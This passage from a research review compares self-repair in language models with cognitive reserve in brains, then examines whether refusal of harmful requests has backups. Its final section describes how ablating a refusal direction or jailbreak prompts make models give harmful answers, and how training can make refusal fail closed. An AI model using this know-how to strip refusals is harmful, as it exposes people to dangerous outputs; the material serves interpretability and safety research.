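The 30% is a share of the ablated head's direct effect, while the 4.5% is a share of the change in one later neuron's contribution. In the worked example above, rescaling the stream by 2% added 0.30 to a logit of 15, which is 60% of a direct effect of 0.5. The same rescaling would change a neuron's contribution of −2.9 by only about 0.06. Rescaling can therefore restore much of the head's lost direct effect while explaining very little of the change in one neuron's contribution.

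The experiments also changed the stream in different ways. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with an unrelated one, which usually shrinks the stream. Ahmad and colleagues exchanged the core's activation for its partner's, which does not necessarily shrink the stream and can enlarge it at larger doses. They say their result does not carry over to deletion. Rescaling also cannot explain why a neuron's effect switched from opposition to support in several of their models, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign.

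When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed, the backup heads in GPT-2 small also kept about 81% of their growth in importance. Rescaling therefore explains a substantial part of why a logit stays up after a head is deleted, but only a small part of why later components change their contributions.

### Dormant backups or standing opposition

Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant components that become active when the name movers fail. Ahmad and colleagues say that the heads were already responding to the name movers, and that the ablation only weakens an existing connection. Much of the evidence fits both descriptions. The backups' importance grows gradually as the name movers weaken, as a negative gamma predicts. Freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact model makes the damage worse, but freezing a counterweight would do the same, because it would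 keep subtracting.

Ahmad and colleagues' linear equation describes even the perfectly dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' proof. That backup contributes (1 − q) × w, where q is 1 with the primary heads present and 0 without them. If w is 2 and q can take values in between, the contribution is 2 − 2q, which is the linear equation with an own term of 2, a gamma of −2 and q as the dose. The backup contributes nothing in the intact model only because the two terms cancel when q is 1.

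Ahmad and colleagues' results include a neuron much like this in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, with an own term of 0.095 and a gamma of −0.093. It contributes almost nothing to the verdict in the intact model, but 0.095 points when the core's signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues count it as a counterweight, but Gong and colleagues could reasonably call it a dormant backup, though a very weak one.

A negative gamma therefore does not show that a component originally opposed the right answer. Ablating the component in the intact model is a more direct test. Removing a component that opposes the right name should raise the margin, but when Gong and colleagues removed the eight backup heads from the intact model, the margin fell by 0.30. Removing the backups did far more harm after the name movers were gone. If the backups had merely stopped opposing the right name, removing them then should have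 made less difference than before.

The backups in GPT-2 small thus supported the right name all along, and the name movers limited how much. McDougall and colleagues traced this limit to the backups' attention, and Ahmad and colleagues' analysis of the weights supports this. They found that heads respond more strongly to the name movers when their queries, which determine where they attend, align better with what the name movers write. The alignment of their keys and values has no such effect.

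Rushing and Nanda also report that the backup heads copy names in other kinds of text. When the backups were given the residual stream that the name movers normally read, they began copying the name. They already had the ability and the information to do so, but the name movers' output had kept them from doing it. So the compensation is a release, but the released heads can copy the name themselves. Head 10.7 differs because it can only stop subtracting.

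Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest a general explanation for such behaviour, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer may reduce whatever error remains in the answer represented in the residual stream. If one head has already supplied the name, later heads have less error to correct, and if that head is missing, they have more. In support, Rushing and Nanda found a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributed less when they added its own output to its input. However, the hypothesis does not fit specialised heads such as the S-inhibition heads, which other heads do not seem to replace.

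None of this excludes true recruitment elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component might ignore the core in the intact model and respond only once the core is gone. Their method could also miss some backups. At a dose of 0, the core no longer indicates which name is right, but it still produces an output halfway between its outputs for the two names, so a backup that responds when no name has been written might not react.

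Head 10.6 may be an example. Its direct contribution tripled when Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers, but Ahmad and colleagues could not distinguish its gamma from zero. The two studies also differed in other ways. For example, Ahmad and colleagues changed only two of the three name movers.

### An experiment that could decide

To tell release from recruitment, researchers would have to change the primary heads' output in small steps, from somewhat above its normal strength down to zero. They should separately vary the part of the output that distinguishes the two names and the part that is the same for both. They could then let one candidate respond at a time while holding the normalisation and all other later components fixed.

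If a component is under constant restraint, its contribution should fall as soon as the primary heads become stronger than normal and rise as soon as they become weaker. If the model recruits the component only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat while the primary heads are near their normal strength and begin to rise once they weaken past some threshold.

The existing experiments come close to this but rely on averages. Gong and colleagues averaged over backup heads, and Ahmad and colleagues over hundreds of pairs of prompts. If eight heads each switched on at a different level of damage, their average would still rise gradually. The same could happen if one head switched on at different levels for different prompts. Researchers would therefore need to examine each head on each prompt separately.

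The sign of the component's contribution in the intact model would settle what kind of release it was. If the component was lowering the right answer's logit, its response to the damage may be only a weakening of that effect. If it was raising the logit or leaving it unchanged, and raises it more after the damage, it is replacing part of the lost contribution.

### Latent capacity in models and brains

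An ablated model cannot reorganise in Makin and Krakauer's sense, because no head can gain a new way of processing its input while the weights stay fixed. The dispute over self-repair is therefore about how the model used its existing abilities before the damage.

GPT-2 small has a close counterpart to their example of a spot on the brain's map whose label changes from "arm" to "face" even though it doesn't respond more to the face. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are listed as backups, although removing the name movers cannot have changed these two heads' output.

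The other backups are more like the right hemisphere in the theory that the left hemisphere suppresses it until a stroke releases it. Chang and Lambon Ralph's network recovered without any such suppression, and brain scans have not settled whether patients' recovery depends on release from suppression. The evidence is more direct in GPT-2 small, because McDougall and colleagues traced how the name movers' output reduces the backups' attention.

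## What training contributes: the origin of redundancy and relearning after damage

Researchers usually trace cognitive reserve to experience, such as schooling, demanding work or a second language. A language model's backup heads and counterweights must come from its training, but it isn't obvious why training would produce them. As McGrath and colleagues point out, a model in ordinary use never loses a layer, so the ability to compensate for a missing layer looks like a waste of parameters.

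### Why training might produce backups

The researchers who found the backup heads in GPT-2 small suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. This keeps the network from depending on any one part, which should encourage duplicates. But McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect, a form of self-repair, in a model trained without any form of dropout. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, although dropout may still add to it.

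Dropout doesn't guarantee resistance to damage either. Tuladhar, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Neurodegeneration in silico With Deep Learning*, trained 25 image-recognition networks with 30% dropout in two layers near the output. Setting 0.2% of a network's connections to zero measurably reduced its accuracy. This evidence is weak because the damage also reached the 16 layers without dropout.

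McGrath and colleagues suggest that backups arise through "natural dropout". Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce the model's prediction error. If some of these steps accidentally break a component, performance will drop less in a network with a backup than in one without, so training may favour backups. They call this a conjecture. They also mention another possible cause, superposition, in which features share neurons so that a model can represent more features than it has neurons.

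If natural dropout is real, the pressure to keep backups should weaken late in training, when developers lower the learning rate and each update changes the weights less. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports a pattern that would fit this prediction. In openly available language models, storing the weights at lower precision did abruptly more harm once the learning rate fell, regardless of the amount of training text. However, lower precision disturbs every weight a little rather than removing a whole attention head.

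The iterative inference hypothesis holds that each layer corrects errors left by earlier layers, which could explain why backups form even without damage during training. Suppose the name movers sometimes fail on an unusual sentence. A later head that supplies the name only when it is missing would reduce the model's error on ordinary text, and it would also supply the name when a researcher removes the name movers.

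The evidence for iterative inference is still thin. Besides the head in GPT-2 Medium that contributed less when it received its own output, it includes older experiments on image networks with a residual stream. McGrath and colleagues cite these as finding that such networks behave like collections of shallower networks, whose layers often don't depend on one another. That explains why a network can survive the loss of a layer, but not why a later layer would do more afterwards. Iterative inference also doesn't obviously explain why the larger Pythia models, most of which have more layers for correcting errors, repaired less than the smaller ones.

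### How circuits change during training

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Researchers can use these to see when a mechanism appears.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traced how attention heads that suppress copying develop during training. In a model with 160 million parameters, one such head put only 0.9% of its attention on the relevant word after 2,000 training steps, when the model was doing worst on the task. It put 85% there after 3,000 steps and 93% by the end of training. At the same three points, a score for the head's output, which is more negative when suppression is stronger, was −0.03, −1.3 and −6.2. Such a head seems to develop after the copying it opposes, as one would expect if later components learn to correct earlier ones. But the researchers chose the head in the finished model and traced it backwards,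 so another head might have suppressed copying earlier.

A grammatical task shows how much a circuit can change while the behaviour stays the same. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed Pythia-1B and ten separate training runs of Pythia-410M. The models had to prefer "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", and a pair counted as correct only if both preferences were right. After 512 steps, every model got less than 2% of the pairs right. The median accuracy of the ten 410M models was 96.9% after 2,000 steps and 91.7% at the end of training, after 143,000 steps.

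At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues looked for the smallest group of neurons at the subject noun that passed two tests. Ablating the group had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing the group's activations with those from the partner sentence had to shift the preference at least halfway towards the other verb. The group usually shrank, unevenly, until about the middle of training. In Pythia-1B it had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000.

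The attention heads also changed during training. In Pythia-1B, heads 15.7 and 15.2 at first carried information about whether the noun was singular or plural to the end of the phrase. By step 18,000, head 13.7 had become the most important, and the neurons gradually came to work through it. No model had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. These comparisons are within each run. Comparing head numbers across runs would mean little, because each run starts from different random weights and any head in a layer could end up with a given function.

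Redundancy may also arise when a backup is left over from an earlier version of the circuit, since head 15.2 kept a weaker role after head 13.7 took over. Yao and colleagues did not measure self-repair, so this is only a guess. Their results show that redundancy was limited by the end of training. Ablating head 13.7 alone removed 67% of Pythia-1B's preference for the right verb, even though the outputs of later components could still change in response. Head 13.7 passes on information that later components depend on, as do the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which also lack good replacements.

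Two of the ten smaller models also had sudden jumps in prediction error, around steps 83,000 and 123,000. In both, the number of neurons needed to account for the behaviour rose sharply at the time of the jump. Natural dropout would require accidents of this sort. But large jumps happened in only two runs, so such accidents could be a general cause of redundancy only if smaller ones have a similar effect.

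Further training on a particular task may increase self-repair. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), researchers trained GPT-2 small further on the name task and measured the self-repair of name mover head 9.9. Self-repair grew in proportion to training time until it changed abruptly. The researchers suspect that dropout and a general strengthening of the circuit produced more backup heads, but they did not confirm this. Training may also have increased the head's contribution to the logit, which would leave more to restore when the head is removed and could explain part of the growth.

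### Retraining damaged networks

Retraining a damaged network, as in the two-hemisphere speech model described earlier, resembles recovery from brain injury more closely than self-repair does. Researchers have since tried retraining larger damaged networks.

Some of this work imitates posterior cortical atrophy, a form of Alzheimer's disease that mainly damages the visual areas of the brain. Tuladhar and colleagues set random connections to zero in steps of 0.1%, without retraining. Before the damage, their networks recognised 100 kinds of object with 76.5% accuracy. With 30% of the connections gone, accuracy fell to 1%, which is chance.

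The damaged networks' first errors resembled those of patients, who may mistake a fork for a knife. Until the damage reached 1.3%, the networks' wrong answers were as likely as before to be in the right category, such as calling a rose another kind of flower. But the networks were much more fragile than a brain. Tuladhar and colleagues mention patients whose cortex was 10% to 20% thinner in the affected regions at diagnosis, and note that the brain, unlike their networks, can adapt as the disease progresses.

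Moore, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of neuroplasticity in a CNN-based in-silico model of neurodegeneration*, added retraining after damage. They used the same type of network on an easier task, in which it recognized ten kinds of object with 93.7% accuracy. In each of 15 rounds, they deleted 20% of the remaining connections at random, then retrained the network with three passes through the original training images while keeping the deleted connections at zero.

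The first deletion reduced accuracy to 10%, again no better than chance, and retraining brought it back to 92.4%. Accuracy collapsed after each deletion and recovered after retraining. Even with 96.5% of its connections gone, the network recovered to 77.6%. Retraining also made its internal activity more like that of the healthy network. In the first round, retraining raised the correlation between the two from 0.25 to 0.78.

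So a network can have almost no useful self-repair and still relearn nearly everything. Size alone did not determine how well a network relearned. Moore and colleagues repeated the experiment on a compressed network that kept only 8.5% of the original weights. This network started at 93.3%. When each network had about 0.7 million connections left, the compressed one recovered to 88.1% and the full one to 77.6%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because by then the full network had been through 15 rounds of damage and the compressed one through four.

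In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) examined where a lost ability reappears in language models. They trained small models to find names of people, places and organisations in text, and ranked the neurons by how distinctively each responded to place names. They then deleted the top-ranked half of the neurons and retrained the models. The deletion lowered the score of DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter model, from 0.937 to 0.034, where 1 means finding every name without error. Retraining raised it to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight.

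Neurons that responded strongly to place names were most common in DistilBERT's last layer before the damage, and two layers earlier after retraining. The neurons that took over had often responded to related words before. One, for example, had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze", and came to respond to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well. This fits Makin and Krakauer's view that recovery builds on existing capacities, although Lo and colleagues caution that the link between old and new responses is loose.

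Their method of choosing neurons worked less well in DistilGPT2. Deleting the supposed place-name neurons lowered the model's score from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting the same number of neurons at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Evidently, the model needed some other neurons more than the chosen ones. After retraining, both versions scored at least slightly above their starting points, perhaps because the extra training would have improved an undamaged model too.

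In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) imitated aphasia in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 MLP layers consists of 64 smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. The researchers damaged the experts one by one to find out which mattered for grammar and which for meaning. They overwrote each expert's weights with random numbers because injured brain tissue often stays active without working properly.

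In one copy of the model, they then damaged the most important 10% of the grammar experts to imitate Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical. In a second copy, they damaged the top 20% of the meaning experts to imitate Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. They did not damage a few experts that mattered for both grammar and meaning. When asked how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, the first copy kept repeating the word "classic".

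Finally, the researchers froze the damaged experts and retrained the healthy ones on everyday conversations. They scored grammar by how often the model ranked the correct sentence in a pair higher, and meaning by how closely its ratings of sentence similarity correlated with people's. The table compares the recovery with recovery in the other studies.

| Study | Damage | Before damage | After damage | After retraining | Share of loss regained |
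|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | 20% of connections | 93.7% | 10.0% | 92.4% | 98% |
| Moore and colleagues | 96.5% of connections, in 15 rounds | 93.7% | about 10% | 77.6% | 81% |
| Lo and colleagues, DistilBERT | Half of the neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.928 | 99% |
| Wang, Sun and colleagues, grammar | Top 10% of grammar experts | 75.4% | 57.4% | 65.4% | 44% |
| Wang, Sun and colleagues, meaning | Top 20% of meaning experts | 0.569 | 0.089 | 0.210 | 25% |

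The aphasia model seems to recover worst, but its retraining was also the least direct. The other networks practised the task they were tested on. When Wang, Sun and colleagues retrained their model on examples from the grammar and meaning tests and scored it on the remaining examples, it reached 98.9% and 0.619, better than before the damage. Scores above the original level probably reflect practice at the test more than restored language, which makes it hard to say how much of any recovery here is due to spare capacity and how much to the choice of training material. After every round, the image networks also did roughly the equivalent of repeating a whole childhood of language learning, which a patient cannot do.

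A follow-up, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), compared OLMoE with a similar model that has no experts, using questions from a clinical aphasia test. In both models, damaging parts linked with one type of aphasia caused a more aphasia-like decline than equal damage to random parts. The link between particular parts and symptoms was clearer in OLMoE.

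### Equal damage after different training

To test cognitive reserve itself, researchers need to do the same damage to models that differ in their training. Daras, Gkalitsiou and colleagues did this with bilingualism in mind in *Multitasking Models are Robust to Structural Failure* (2022). They trained one copy of GPT-2 small further on English Wikipedia and another on a mixture of English and Greek, with equal amounts of text, then deleted random attention weights from both.

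Before any damage, the English model predicted English film reviews much better than the bilingual model, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 36 compared with 76. As the damage increased, the English model deteriorated faster and eventually did worse than the bilingual model. The researchers also trained both models on several classification tasks, three of which appear below. The grammar score is a correlation, where 0 is chance, and the other two are accuracies.

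| Task | Training | Undamaged | 20% of weights deleted | 45% of weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | English | 0.908 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Judging sentiment | English and Greek | 0.862 | 0.859 | 0.773 |
| Matching questions | English | 0.876 | 0.804 | 0.632 |
| Matching questions | English and Greek | 0.843 | 0.786 | 0.636 |
| Judging grammar | English | 0.437 | 0.326 | 0.060 |
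| Judging grammar | English and Greek | 0.218 | 0.179 | 0.042 |

On sentiment, the heaviest damage lowered the English model's score by 0.257 points and the bilingual model's by 0.089. In the equation for reserve in people, this difference would make d positive, which is the evidence that experience reduces the effect of damage. The bilingual model also lost less on grammar, but it started with half the English model's score and never caught up. A model that starts with a lower score has fewer points to lose, so it can produce a positive d without any reserve. The sentiment result is more convincing because the bilingual model ended with the higher score.

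Daras and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why varied training might help. They consider a simple linear model that compresses its input into a few numbers and uses those numbers for several tasks. If random noise disturbs the weights that do the compressing, then:

average error = error without noise + slope × variance of the noise

The slope is the sum of the squared weights that turn the compressed numbers into answers, divided by the number of tasks. In the paper's smallest example, the model compresses its input into a single number, and the tasks have nothing in common. The slope is 1/2 with two tasks and 1/3 with three. For inputs of length 1 in random directions, the error without noise is about 0.17 with two tasks and 0.22 with three. At a noise variance of 0.5, the errors are 0.42 and 0.39, so the three-task model now has the smaller error.

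In experiments with images and news articles, where the models started out about equally good, those trained on more tasks withstood noise better. This advantage disappears if the tasks overlap too much. The protection comes from smaller weights, which amplify the noise less, and no component has to take over from another. This is closer to neural reserve than to neural compensation. The bilingual GPT-2 models also had smaller attention weights, but this doesn't prove that the same mechanism protected them.

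More training of the same kind can instead make a model more vulnerable to damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text, then added the same amount of random noise to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise increased its perplexity. Beyond a certain amount of training, models also had higher perplexity after the noise was added than models with less training, so the larger increase was not just a result of starting from a lower perplexity.

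A related effect appeared in the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B. After further training to follow instructions, the version first trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the version first trained on 2.3 trillion. Springer and colleagues did not find this in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The learning rate might explain some of the difference between published checkpoints, but in the small models it had fallen to zero by the end of every run. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) speculates that what a model learns late depends on what it learned early, so damage to the early features spreads further.

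*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tested another kind of disturbance, small changes during later training. Longer initial training made small image models more stable but did not consistently do the same for language models. So far, variety looks like a better counterpart to education than quantity, although the evidence for variety in language models comes mostly from GPT-2 small.

Some studies have tested reserve in the strict sense, but Daras and colleagues began with unequal language models, and neither they nor Springer and colleagues measured whether later components compensated. A better experiment would train perhaps ten models on varied text and ten on narrow text, all with the same size, number of tokens and learning rates. Size should be fixed because, as *Brain and Cognitive Reserve* (2016) explains, people with equal brain reserve can differ in cognitive reserve.

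All twenty models would then train on the same text until they did equally well on the test task. This may not erase the effects of their earlier training. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), most of 20 pairs of networks came to behave alike after shared final training but still differed internally. In a longer test, the difference remained after 50,000 more updates.

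Researchers would next delete the same share of weights from every model. They would repeat this with many random selections, because *Modeling cognitive deficits following neurodegenerative diseases and traumatic brain injuries* (2016) found that equal amounts of damage had very different effects depending on which weights were hit. They would also remove heads that make equal direct contributions to the answer, first letting later components respond and then holding those components at their outputs from the intact model. If the models with varied training do better only when later components can respond, their advantage is compensation, but if they do better in both conditions, it is neural reserve.

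*A complex network perspective on brain disease* (2025) reports that people with more cognitive reserve tend to have more alternative paths between brain regions, though it is unclear what kind of damage these paths protect against. Counting backup heads in the two groups of models could show whether varied training builds similar alternatives. Retraining the damaged models on the same text would test relearning separately, since the image networks relearned almost everything even though they couldn't repair themselves.

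## Whether a model's refusal of harmful requests has backups

Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a language model to refuse harmful requests. They give it examples of refusals or reward safe answers over harmful ones. If the components behind refusal fail, the rest of the model may still work well enough to answer a dangerous question fluently and correctly. GPT-2 small has backup heads for the name task, but the evidence so far mostly suggests that refusal has no similar backups.

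### How a model represents refusal

The residual stream at any point is a vector with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, and a concept is more strongly present when the vector extends further along its direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that refusal also corresponds to a direction, which the researchers calculated as the average difference between the activations that harmful and harmless requests produce. When the researchers removed this direction, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions refused far fewer. When they added it, the models refused harmless instructions.

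Later work found more than one such direction. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, describe research that models refusal as a cone containing several independent directions, with the average difference as its axis. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety and those made because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related ones resembled one another most. But steering a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, with fewer harmful answers but more refusals of harmless requests. The researchers attribute this to a core of features that all kinds of refusal share, with other features mainly shaping the style of the refusal.

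Some refusal features may affect only how a model refuses. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that removing a group of refusal features from Gemma-2-9B reduced formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75% in one test. In another 15% of cases, the model changed the subject or reframed the request, and in only 10% did it neither formally refuse nor deflect. Measuring refusal by stock phrases such as "I cannot" can therefore overstate how much protection a model has lost.

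### Several features, but one point of failure

A safeguard fails open if partial failure permits the unsafe action, like an electric lock that opens in a power cut, and fails closed if partial failure still blocks it. Coalson and Hong (2026) argue in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that refusal in current models fails open even though it involves several features.

They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 200 harmful requests, using an automated judge to decide whether the answers were harmful. The intact models gave harmful answers to at most 2.5% of the requests. Removing a single refusal direction raised that share to between 60% and 92%. The judge looked for harmful content, so a change in the wording of refusals cannot explain the rise. Even after the removal, Gemma2-9B gave no harmful answer to 40% of the requests.

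The same weakness shows up in jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. All six jailbreak methods that Coalson and Hong examined weakened the refusal direction, by up to 83%. This correlation doesn't show that the weakening makes jailbreaks succeed, but they also tested that in a version of Gemma2-9B with extra refusal training. One attack succeeded on 82% of requests and almost eliminated the signal along the refusal direction. When they restored that signal, the attack never succeeded. Adding a random signal of the same size instead left its success rate at 80%.

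### Overlapping circuits and further safety neurons

Other researchers have found what looks like considerable redundancy. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters before any safety training. In one test, these models already refused between 16% and 48% of harmful requests. Yu and colleagues gave every MLP neuron an on-off switch and trained the switches to find a small group of neurons that could produce refusals by itself while the rest of the model complied.

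In each model, they found a circuit containing less than 1% of the neurons. Running alone, it refused every harmful request in a new test set, while the rest of the model refused none. On another test, disabling the circuit raised the share of harmful answers from 33–48% to about 90%, and disabling random neurons had much less effect. However, the search rewarded only refusal, so the isolated circuit might refuse harmless requests too.

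When Yu and colleagues repeated the search from scratch on the same model, they found different circuits that could also produce refusals on their own. These circuits overlapped by only 26% on average (the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one). They also followed a circuit through the early safety training of Llama-3-8B, starting each search from the previous checkpoint's circuit. The overlap between successive circuits fell from 98% to 78% over 20 checkpoints. Some of this drift may come from the search itself, since repeated searches of the same model can find quite different circuits.

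Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched for safety neurons in ten models that accept both text and images. For each neuron they tested, they replaced its activation with its average on harmless requests and measured how much less likely the model became to begin a refusal. They counted the neuron as a safety neuron if the drop was reliably larger than for randomly chosen neurons. They then held all the safety neurons they had found at those averages and searched again, for three rounds in total.

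In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 safety neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38% to 78% of the eventual total. Later rounds did not always find fewer. In Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking, the rounds found 50, 55 and 25, and a fourth might have found more.

Li and colleagues consider the neurons found in later rounds to be backups that self-repair had hidden. But some of these neurons may have mattered all along. Each round tested only a limited number of the most promising candidates, so setting aside the first group made room to test others. To identify backups, researchers would have to show that a neuron's effect grew after the loss of the first group, as Gong and colleagues did for the heads in GPT-2 small.

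Whatever these later neurons are, refusal depended on the full set, though much more in some models than in others. The set contained between 48 and 130 neurons per model, at most about 0.01% of the total. Holding all of them at their average activations on harmless requests lowered the refusal rate for openly harmful requests by an average of 43 percentage points. In Qwen3-VL-2B, refusals fell from 93% to 6%, but in Qwen3.5-9B they fell only from 98% to 90%. Some models mainly lost their standard refusal phrases and still declined in other words.

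### Why refusal can look redundant and still collapse

Removing one of Yu and colleagues' circuits damages the others too, because they share neurons. If two circuits have 1,000 neurons each and 26% of their combined neurons are in both, they share about 413, so removing the first also removes about two-fifths of the second. The search had also selected each circuit so that removing it would make the model comply. Finding several circuits therefore shows that different groups of neurons can each produce refusals, but not that one takes over when another fails.

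Different components may also depend on the same signal. Removing a refusal direction throughout the model deletes whatever any component writes along that direction, including anything a later head writes to compensate. This is a harsher test than removing three name movers, whose backups could still write the name. Self-repair could help only by using another direction, and ordinary safety training puts little pressure on a model to learn one, because the model never has to refuse without the first.

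*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) measured how much refusal depends on this shared signal. Removing the refusal direction at one layer reduced the log-odds of refusal on 64 harmful requests from 4.9 to −4.1, or from a probability of about 99% to 2%. Removing it at every layer reduced the log-odds to −12.6, so other layers were evidently still contributing to the signal after the single-layer removal, but much too little to preserve the refusals.

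In a second experiment, the researchers disabled a large group of connections that feed the signal, and the refusal rate fell from 94% to 20%. They then left the connections disabled and restored only the signal's usual strength along the refusal direction at one layer, which recovered 94.2% of the lost log-odds. In this experiment, many connections affected refusal through a single bottleneck. The researchers do not claim that all refusal depends on one direction.

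Refusal also takes several steps, and extra components at one step cannot replace a missing step. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) describes three steps: detection heads attend to the harmful part of a request, safety neurons strengthen the resulting signal, and refusal heads turn it into a refusal. Similarly, the backup name movers in the name task cannot replace the S-inhibition heads that direct them.

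To test the chain, Chu and colleagues ran six models on pairs of requests that differed in one word, such as "bomb" and "model". While each model processed the harmless request, the researchers replaced the detection heads' output with their output from the harmful one. In five models, this change alone produced between 39% and 71% of the usual difference in the refusal heads' signal. In Llama 3 it produced only 18%, so that model probably has other routes from detection to refusal. Yet Llama 3 was also among the models Coalson and Hong found most vulnerable to the loss of one direction, probably because its various routes lead to the same signal.

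The effect of damage also depends on which components are removed. Chu and colleagues found that removing up to 5% of heads or 3% of neurons at random hardly changed the refusal heads' signal, while removing the same number of detection heads or safety neurons sharply reduced it. A model that passes a test with random damage may therefore still be vulnerable to an attack on particular components.

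The number of safety components also doesn't show how reliably a model will refuse. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied MLP weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training, four layers at a time. At each step, they added the group of layers that produced the most refusals. In five of six sequences, at least one addition reduced the number of refusals. Each test used at most 30 harmful requests, so small reductions may be due to chance, but the result fits the evidence that some components oppose others.

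### Whether ordinary training spreads refusal out

Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of training models to refuse, applying each to three base models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The first trained the model to imitate safe answers, the second added written reasoning about whether each request was harmful, and the third, ORPO, trained the model to prefer safe answers to harmful ones.

In Gemma-2-9B, training with either imitation or ORPO spread the influence on refusal fairly evenly over the components tested, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as redundant encoding. An even spread does not by itself make refusal robust, since jailbreaks succeeded 44.2% of the time against the imitation version and 3.4% of the time against the ORPO version. Both versions also refused about a third of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The version trained with reasoning had a less even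 spread and refused only 0.8% of these requests, but jailbreaks succeeded against it 38.6% of the time.

Concentrating refusal in one circuit can even improve a model's scores on standard tests. Yu and colleagues restricted safety training to the neurons in one refusal circuit of Llama-3-8B. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 5.7% of the requests in one test, compared with 17.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. It also refused 1.6% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 18.8%. These results do not show how the model behaves when that circuit fails.

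### Training a model to refuse in more than one way

One way to make refusal more redundant is a variant of dropout. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) proposes switching off attention heads during safety training, so that more heads learn to support refusal. Coalson and Hong's method is more selective, because it takes away the particular signals that the model currently relies on. It repeats four steps:

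1. Search the current model for a direction that causes refusals when it is present and whose loss prevents them.
2. Add this direction to those from earlier rounds, and block all of them while the model processes harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests despite the block. With the block off, also train it to keep its original answers to 4,700 harmless requests.
4. Return to the first step with the retrained model.

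Write h for the activations at some point in the model and Q for a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together cover all the refusal directions found so far. The block is then:

blocked h = h − QQᵀh

Suppose h has only three entries, 3, 4 and 2, and the first refusal direction lies along the first entry. Blocking that direction changes h to 0, 4 and 2, so the model must learn to refuse requests with the other two entries. If its new refusal direction lies along the second entry, blocking it in the next round leaves 0, 0 and 2. In real models, h has thousands of entries, so blocking ten directions still leaves many others the model could use.

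The third step has to balance two aims:

loss = error on refusals with the block on + λ × change in harmless answers with the block off

Without the second term, a model could reduce its loss by refusing everything. Raising λ from 0 to 2 increased the share of harmless requests that Gemma2-2B answered from 40.8% to 94.5%, but it also raised the success rate of attacks from 0.1% to 1.8%. Coalson and Hong chose a λ of 1 and ran ten rounds.

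The method resembles the experiment in which removing all but one whisker from mice strengthened the brain's response to the remaining whisker. Here, however, the blocked directions become available again after training, so the model can use both the old and new directions.

To check whether the new directions worked as backups, Coalson and Hong trained a second version of Llama3-8B in which each round blocked only the latest direction, instead of every earlier direction as in the first version. Both versions ended up with several directions that could cause refusals. Removing all ten directions raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 97% in the second version, but only to 1% in the first. Counting refusal directions would therefore not have shown that only the first version could still refuse without them.

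The first five directions were all active when the fully trained model read a harmful request, so in this respect they resemble neural reserve more than a dormant backup. Jailbreaks weakened each of them by 10% to 58%, and which one they weakened most depended on the attack. The last five directions were hardly active, so something else must sustain the refusals when all ten are gone. Coalson and Hong have not identified it, but they suggest that it may not be a direction.

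### Results, costs and limits of the tests

Coalson and Hong applied their training to five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and tested them against six jailbreak methods. The attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average. The table compares this with the original models and four other kinds of safety training. "Similar to harmful" refers to harmless requests with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The last column gives the approximate computation per training step relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

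| Training | Attack success | Ordinary harmless requests answered | Harmless requests similar to harmful ones answered | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.4% | 98.4% | 92.4% | – |
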